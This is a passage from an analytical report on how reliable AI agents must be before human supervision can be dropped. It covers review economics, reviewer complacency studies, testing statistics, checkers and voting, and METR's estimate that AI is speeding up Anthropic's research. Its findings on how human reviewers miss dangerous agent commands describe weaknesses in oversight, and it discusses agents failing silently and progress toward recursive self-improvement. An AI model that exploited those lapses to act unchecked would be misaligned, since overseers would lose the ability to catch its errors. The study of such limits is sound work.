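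Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and economic value, so easier tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. But Claude rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes, and it may have misjudged some. If the figures are roughly right, a competent supervisor can double an agent's success rate, partly by asking for the right thing.

Responsibility is harder to measure. In the ExxonMobil framework, Zheng and colleagues hold that an agent shouldn't have more autonomy than the organization is prepared to answer for. Once nobody supervises the individual steps, nobody will notice an ambiguous instruction, so the people who set the goals and limits have to get them right in advance.

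Supervision inflated the safety record of self-driving cars in the same way. Google blamed people for all of the dozen or more accidents its cars had been in by April 2016. But Fortune (2016) reported that human drivers had stopped the cars from causing an accident 13 times, so the cars might have caused 13 accidents without anyone at the wheel.

Software projects similarly record whether maintainers accept or reject an agent's proposed changes, called pull requests. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 accepted requests and found that reviewers had asked for revisions or made changes themselves in 15.4% of them. These often concerned missing tests or the project's own conventions, not the core of the change. Acceptance rates can also make agents look worse than they are. Of 353 rejected requests, only 35.7% showed a clear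 failure by the agent, and many of the others were duplicates or had been superseded by other work.

### When review stops paying

Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of its tasks and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Then 1% of tasks reach customers with an error, so the service looks 99% reliable. If the company removes the reviewer, errors rise fivefold. Removing a reviewer who catches 90% of errors raises them tenfold, which is a loss of one nine of reliability.

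The company may still be right to stop reviewing. Review costs more than it saves when:

error rate × catch rate × loss per error < cost of a review

In the example, each review prevents 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 errors on average. A $10 review is worth paying for only when an error costs more than $10 ÷ 0.04 = $250.

| Agent's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors that get through | Review pays if an error costs more than |
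|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | $250 |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | $500 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.02% | $12,500 |

The average loss per error must include rare disasters. If 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $50 each and the remaining one costs $1 million, the average is about $1,050. Review is then well worth $10, even though nearly every error costs much less than $250.

The cost of a review can also change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Longer reviews raise the threshold, so a company might stop reviewing because reviews have become too expensive, even if the agent has not become more reliable.

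By this arithmetic, the same agent can be ready to work alone on one task but not on another. With a 5% error rate, it could label incoming emails unsupervised if a wrong label costs $5, but not approve refunds if a wrong approval costs $400. Because the agent can become ready for each task at a different time, a single autonomy level leaves out most of the dates that matter to its users.

Software projects already seem to work this way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that accept some pull requests without review. These projects accepted 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, 41% of their changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates were between 8% and 14% for every type. The most likely explanation is that maintainers decide what to review based on how risky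 it seems.

Unreviewed changes aren't necessarily safe. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), popular projects received 33,596 pull requests from agents. The study's counts imply that about 39% of these had any recorded review and only 16% had any from a person, since other agents did much of the reviewing. Maintainers may have read some of the rest without leaving a comment. Where they didn't, the agent was already working without a human supervisor, whether or not anyone had shown that it could do so safely.

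### Why half-supervision is unstable

Reviewers will probably become less alert as the agent improves, but the table assumes they won't. If the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but its reviewer gets bored and catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, the share of tasks that go out with an error rises from 1% to 1.2%, even though the agent is better.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of this problem. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

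Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. Even skilled operators need time to understand what a plant is doing, so some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to handle an unusual problem under pressure without that preparation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

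Level 3 driving puts an ordinary car owner in that operator's position, free to look away until the car signals for them to take over. The Autopian's *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage* objects that SAE International's standard doesn't make clear how long the handover should take. An engineer told the magazine that if the lane markings disappear, a car may be able to continue safely for about three seconds using its cameras, or up to 30 seconds with other sensors as well. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels 50 metres in three seconds. The car also has to detect when the driver needs to take over, which it won't always do.

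The Level 2 systems that carmakers now favour avoid the sudden handover, but supervising them is still boring. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes' newest system can drive through a city from start to destination while the driver only watches. As The Autopian points out, the better a Level 2 system drives, the less closely people tend to watch it.

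An AI agent can often pause until its supervisor is ready, so few handovers are as urgent as those in cars, but the supervisor's attention still lapses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's requests to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

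The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Its data on real users are more encouraging about some kinds of review. Users approve 97% of individual requests, most of which are probably harmless, but they reject 39% of Claude's plans. People seem to use their judgment more when an agent asks a few important questions than dozens of trivial ones. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

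Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied subtler errors. They asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

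Participants seemed more likely to fix a silent defect if they had just seen a visible failure. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for difficulty. If this holds more widely, people reviewing a reliable agent's work will become complacent very quickly. Feedback may help, since participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed.

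Companies might try to keep reviewers alert by planting errors for them to find, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Better displays also have limits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Some accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

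Experienced supervisors may adapt better than these experiments suggest. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users stop approving every step but interrupt more often during complex tasks. That could be more efficient supervision if they interrupt at the right moments, but experience doesn't guarantee that they will. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers used to coding agents often treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

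If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, removing them raises the number that get through by 16%. At that catch rate, a $10 review of an agent that errs 5% of the time pays only if an error costs more than about $1,470. A company could reasonably decide to drop such a weak check. But it couldn't use the check's records to show that the agent was safe, since the reviewers would have missed most of the failures.

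### The burden of proof

The amount of testing an agent needs depends on how rare its failures have to be. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to make that chance no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

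Under what statisticians call the rule of three, showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that does 20 tasks each working day would need 150 working days, or about seven months. One failure raises the total to about 4,700 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 tasks has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. To be likely to pass, an agent has to be much better than the standard being tested.

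The tests also depend on someone noticing the failures. If checkers detect only 39% of errors, as participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 3,000 tasks with no detected errors show only that the agent fails less than about once in 400 tasks. The tests therefore need more careful checking than everyday review provides, or tasks with answers the testers already know.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that deadly failures are rare enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

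Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer still. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile, researchers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so demonstrating a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car that halved the injury rate would need only about 16 million. A large advantage is easier to prove than a small one, which helps explain why Waymo could show fewer injuries long before it had driven billions of miles.

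Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for an even stricter target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through flight hours alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Regulators also rely on analysis of how each part can fail, and they require critical flight software to behave the same way every time. Developers of AI agents can't yet offer comparable analysis, so they rely more on trials.

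### How evidence loses its value

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but an agent's failures often come in groups. Suppose a tester runs 300 tasks ten times each. If the agent always gets the same result when it repeats a task, the 3,000 runs provide only 300 independent results, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. If the correlation between repeated runs is ρ, a standard approximation for groups of m runs is:

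effective number of trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, 3,000 runs give about as much evidence as 545 independent runs. They show a failure rate below about 1 in 180, whereas 3,000 independent runs would show one below 1 in 1,000.

Correlated failures also matter after deployment. A thousand employees will usually misread an instruction in different ways and at different times, but a thousand copies of an agent may all misread it the same way at once. Even if the average number of failures were the same, the agents' failures could overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage.

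The evidence also weakens when conditions change. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks of the kind its developer tested, but once in 50 tasks of a new kind. If the new kind grows to 10% of its work, its overall failure rate nearly triples, to 2.9 per 1,000. Because much of the remaining risk lies in rare situations, a small change in the mix of work can greatly change the failure rate. Removing the supervisor also changes that mix, since nobody will then filter out unsuitable requests or explain unclear ones.

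An agent's track record may count for less when its model is replaced, because the new version may be better on average but fail on tasks that the old one handled well. If the old version failed once in 1,000 tasks, a tester would need about 9,000 trials of the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate. Developers now release new models every few months, so a company that tests an agent only through its daily work may not finish before the next version arrives. The company could keep the old version so that its record stays relevant, but it would then give up the new one's improvements.

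### Ways to shorten the wait

Agents are much easier to test than cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once in simulated workplaces. A test that takes seven months in an office might take a day. The developer can also rerun old tasks on every new version, concentrate on those most likely to cause trouble, and examine any that the old version passed but the new one fails. But a simulation that omits real difficulties, such as confusing customers or outdated records, will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

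Near misses provide more information than disasters because there are more of them. Suppose one near miss in 100 becomes a serious failure. To show that serious failures occur less than once in 100,000 tasks, a company could show that near misses occur less than once in 1,000, which takes 3,000 clean trials instead of 300,000. This works only if the ratio stays the same. Kalra and Paddock describe how car developers examine each takeover by a safety driver to work out what would have happened without it. Software developers can sometimes do better by letting the agent finish its blocked action in a copy of the system.

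In a staged release, a company first lets the agent work alone on tasks where mistakes cost little, then gradually allows it to do more. If an agent errs on 5% of 3,000 tasks and each error costs $50, the company loses $7,500. Reviewing all 3,000 would have cost $30,000. The company can keep checking a random sample to detect whether the agent gets worse. But success on these tasks is weak evidence of success on tasks where mistakes cost more, unless the two kinds of task are similar.

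Waiting for proof also has a downside. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, argue that policymakers should consider both how safe a technology is when it is introduced and how much it will improve through use. Accepting small risks early might bring larger benefits later. This argument is stronger for agents whose mistakes a company can find and reverse than for agents whose first serious mistake could be a disaster.

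Insurers can charge for the risk of failure instead of requiring proof that the agent is reliable. After 300 independent tasks without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If each failure costs $1,000, the expected loss at that upper bound is $10 a task, the same as the cost of review in the earlier example. An insurer might accept that risk long before the agent had completed 3,000 tasks. Insurers would be much more cautious if thousands of customers used the same agent, because one fault could cause all of them to claim at once.

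People also start work without this kind of proof. RAND, a research organization, told American lawmakers in testimony on driverless cars that a licence test can show that a driver has basic skills but can't measure how safe that driver will be. Employers take similar risks with new staff, and usually manage those risks by checking early work closely. Nobody demands 3,000 perfect trials from an intern who drafts meeting notes, so it would be unreasonable to demand them from an agent that does the same task.

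The comparison is less favourable to agents in jobs where mistakes are serious. American drivers cover nearly three trillion miles a year, so insurers know roughly what to expect from a new driver, but a new model may differ from its predecessors in ways nobody has measured. A dangerous driver also controls only one car, whereas a company could give the same faulty agent to 100,000 customers. That company therefore has more reason to test its agent thoroughly than an employer has to test one recruit, and it can afford to because it can divide the cost among its customers.

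## What could make the last steps quicker than the first?

An agent that is often wrong can still do reliable work if something catches its mistakes easily. Agents can also help researchers build better agents, so the last steps to full autonomy may get much more effort than the first ones did. If so, a forecaster who assumes that each step takes as long as the one before could predict too late a date for full autonomy. Both effects have already appeared, but mostly in work where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

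### Checking and trying again

Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can always recognize a correct solution. Ten attempts would all fail only about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10), so the agent and the checker together would be about 99.9% reliable, even though each attempt still succeeds only half the time. Because the agent can stop as soon as an attempt passes, it needs only about two attempts on average.

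Most checkers let some mistakes through. If the program accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones. About 4.8% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong (25 ÷ 525), and more tries don't help, because every new batch of attempts contains the same mix. If p is the chance of success per attempt and f is the share of wrong answers that pass, the formula is:

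share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p) × f ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 99.9% chance of success, with a perfect checker | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the checker passes 5% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 66 | 31% |
| 1% | 688 | 83% |

An imperfect checker does the most damage on hard problems, where most attempts fail. If an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, a perfect checker lets it keep trying until it finds a correct answer. But if the checker catches 95% of mistakes, about five out of six of the answers it accepts are wrong.

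A second checker can help a lot. If an agent is right half the time, each checker passes 5% of wrong answers, and the checkers' misses are independent, only about 0.25% of the answers that pass both are wrong. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice, since Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that an agent always fails, and GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's two-hour tasks.

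Developers can also use a good checker in training, by rewarding a model for attempts that pass. Newsroom America reports that this method, called reinforcement learning, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. A checker can therefore make each of an agent's attempts more likely to succeed, as well as filter out the failures.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could realistically read. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

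The checks took about a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecking the proof with the kernel and then with a second, independently written kernel. None found an error. Five days after the release, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which six different kernels accepted.

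A conventional proof is much harder to check than a Lean proof. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had already been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

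Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, describes months of repeated work by Claude under an expert's guidance. Because of the kernel, nobody had to check that each step was correct, but a person still had to help guide the search. Some results need less guidance. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most from a single prompt, though by mid-November nobody had run the most thorough Lean checks on many of them.

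People also have to make sure that the computer is checking the right thing. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean's shared library already contained a formal statement of the problem, so Alpöge and Claude had a fixed target. In another case Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof, so the Lean proof could be valid even if the written one contains a mistake.

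AI is making exact checks easier to set up. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Programmers can use similar methods to prove that code meets its specification. That would remove many bugs, but it wouldn't show whether the specification describes what the customer wanted.

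### Voting on small steps

If no program can recognize a right answer, an agent can answer the same question several times and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. An agent that got 99% of moves right would make about 10,000 mistakes.

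The researchers split the puzzle into single moves. For each one, they gave a small language model the current position and a strategy to follow, and asked for the next move. They repeated the question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. They also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more likely to be wrong. The system made every move correctly.

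If there are only two possible answers, the model picks the right one with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then:

chance that the wrong answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, voting has these effects:

| Lead required | Answers needed per move, on average | Expected mistakes in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
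| 1 vote | 1 | About 10,500 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 2 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead adds almost two nines of reliability per move and takes about one more answer. Engineers don't have to find or fix rare failures to get those nines. For work like this, the last nines are far easier to add than the first two, which took years of research to build into the model.

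The formula assumes the model's mistakes are random. Suppose that on one move in 10,000, something about the position misleads the model, so it picks the right answer only 40% of the time. The puzzle would contain about 100 such moves. Requiring a four-vote lead would lower the chance of getting each one right from 40% to 16%, because voting favours the most common answer, even when it is wrong. Adding other models to the vote helps only if they make different mistakes.

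The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide into steps. The researchers knew the strategy in advance, and each step had one right move, which the model could work out from a short description of the position. Matching thousands of invoices to payments is fairly similar, but nobody can list the steps for planning a new product until someone has decided what to make. Ten copies of an agent could vote on that decision, but they would choose the most popular idea, which may not be the best.

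### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI agent can help researchers build its successor, whereas a Level 2 car doesn't help its engineers design a Level 4 car. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of this trend recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point. Agents can speed up research long before then, because researchers can check the agents' work.

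The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

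Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
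| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method adds more uncertainty, and Brinsa reports that most alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

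METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

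In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR reached that view by 23 September, before finishing the larger assessment, using its own tests and some information from Anthropic. But it found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

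An earlier evaluation suggests some of what such models lack. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information.

A company can double its pace with models like these because people still direct the research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

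### Will the acceleration continue?

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. AI improves through both better algorithms and more training compute, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If each used to provide half the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then progress from algorithms has to triple for the total to double.

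Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, tripling this speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks the figure is now around ten, because new ideas take more work now that the easiest are gone. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

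Cotra warns that such gains could compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better ones. How quickly this happens depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments, and that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. Increasing both tenfold makes progress ten times faster, but increasing labour alone tenfold makes it only about 3.5 times faster. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration will depend more on how fast Anthropic can obtain chips, which it can't copy like software.

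Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but that a shortage could still slow it later. Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

These differences can change a ladder forecast by years. On the invented ladder with two-year steps, a last step with five times as much work would take ten years at the old pace and five years at twice that pace. If the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles every year, the step takes about two years and two months, close to the two years a forecaster would predict by assuming equal steps. If the last step requires no more work than the others, it takes about nine months at the same accelerating pace,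 and the ladder forecast is more than a year too late.

However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and reliability on real work may not improve as quickly. At OpenAI, the tasks that agents completed without help 80% of the time barely got longer between March and October. That was a different company, but the result is a reason not to assume that doubling the pace of progress on benchmarks also doubles the pace at which agents gain nines of reliability.

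### Fixing every copy at once

Once developers fix a fault in a model, every copy can have the fix as soon as its owner installs the new version, whereas people have to learn the same lesson separately. Running many copies can also expose rare faults quickly. An employee who does 20 tasks each working day would meet a fault that shows up once in a million tasks about once in 200 years, but 100,000 copies of an agent, each doing 20 tasks a day, would together meet it about twice a day.

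This could considerably shorten the time it takes to work through the long tail. In the earlier example, where situations become rarer in proportion to 1/i², the last fault engineers must fix to reach 99.99% reliability occurs once in about 61 million cases. Those 100,000 copies would handle that many cases in a month.

The developer still has to notice the fault, which is difficult when agents fail silently or customers refuse to share their records. A bad update also reaches every copy as easily as a good one. Having many copies therefore helps most when faults are already easy to check for.

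### Slow and hard-to-judge work

Some work can't go much faster however good the agents are. Suppose two of the ten years in the earlier example consist of waiting, perhaps to see whether customers renew their contracts. If AI speeds up everything else tenfold, the step still takes 2.8 years, and it can never take less than two. Running a thousand copies in parallel gives a thousand results at the end of the wait, but an agent that has to learn from one result before making its next decision still has to wait for that result.

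This may already limit AI research. If Anthropic's researchers really are 12 times faster at their own work while the company is only twice as fast overall, much of the process must have sped up far less. If the stages of research follow one another, and AI makes some 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest at all, the rest would have to make up about 45% of the original time. Training runs are an obvious candidate.

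Retrying and voting can make an agent dependable at work that can be scored automatically, such as checking accounts or fixing well-tested software, perhaps within a few years of its first success. They help much less when results arrive quickly but nobody can score them automatically, as in deciding which accounts deserve an investigation or which software is worth building. METR's staff, for example, considered none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful.

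Of these routes, only better models could reach every part of full autonomy, because a model might learn judgment that no checker can supply. Forecasts for automated AI research therefore matter a great deal to forecasts for everything else. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For the second to follow the first that quickly, automated researchers would have to teach models judgment without waiting years to see which decisions turned out well. That might be possible if judgment learned on quick, checkable problems carries over to slow ones, but in METR's tests so far, models have improved faster on the checkable problems.

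## Have forecasts of AI autonomy been too early or too late?

Forecasts of AI autonomy have been wrong in both directions. Forecasts of test scores have been both too high and too low, and the biggest misses were too low. Forecasts that people would soon stop supervising AI have mostly been too early, though it takes much longer to find out that a forecast of this kind was too late.

### Forecasts of test results

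Older forecasts were mostly about AI that could do everything a person can. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI*, and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. If forecasters in each decade put it about the same number of years away, their dates are probably better evidence about forecasters than about AI.

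Forecasts of test scores are easier to grade. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. A year later the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, about AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, and reported results from a separate survey. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast only seven weeks old.

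| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| AI reaches gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2% chance (superforecasters), 9% (experts) | It did, in July 2025 | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
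| METR's 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Too slow |

The coding forecasts for 2025 were further off than they look. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, was 72% when the scenario AI 2027 came out. AI 2027 predicted that the score would rise 13 percentage points by mid-2025, but it rose 2.5.

Cotra's forecast went out of date within weeks. In mid-January, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra forecast 24 hours instead, because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then measured the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, which was about 1.3 of the roughly 2.3 doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year.

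METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was very rough, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra guessed that agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

It is hard to tell whether that correction went too far. According to news reports in November, the strongest models were finishing tasks of about 40 hours, which would put the March guess well above the outcome. But Naam's benchmark-based figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success corresponds to about 130 hours at 50%, using the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, and that would make the March guess right. The January median looks too low on either figure.

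Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025) had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* concluded that progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate, and that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after August 2025.

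Early in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* made the opposite mistake by forecasting progress too late. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, but expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase their spending on reinforcement learning. In November, the reported doubling time was still 3.6 months. The post also suggested that AI might double the speed of a company's research once horizons reached about six months of work, which it expected in early 2028. If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, overall progress there had doubled in speed by October 2026, when horizons were probably closer to a week or a few weeks.

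### Forecasts of unsupervised work

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Two months later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Many people called 2025 the year of agents.

Both forecasts were too early. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers, and Karpathy didn't hand most of his coding to agents until December 2025. By early 2026, METR's follow-up data suggested that newer models did speed developers up. The speedup was probably larger than the raw figures showed, because some developers wouldn't take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

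AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks Altman's and Amodei's forecasts, describes a study of coding agents in its news feed, *The Wire* (2026). The agents increased the amount of code but not of finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough. The agents had become able to write much of the code, but the bottleneck was supervision, which Altman and Amodei had left out of their forecasts.

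AI 2027 was more accurate on this point than on benchmarks. It described 2025 agents that could order food or add up a spreadsheet, checked with the user before buying anything, and struggled to attract many users. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that description as correct and rated most of its other descriptions of 2025 as on pace. They were grading their own forecast, but agents for everyday errands did have few users that year.

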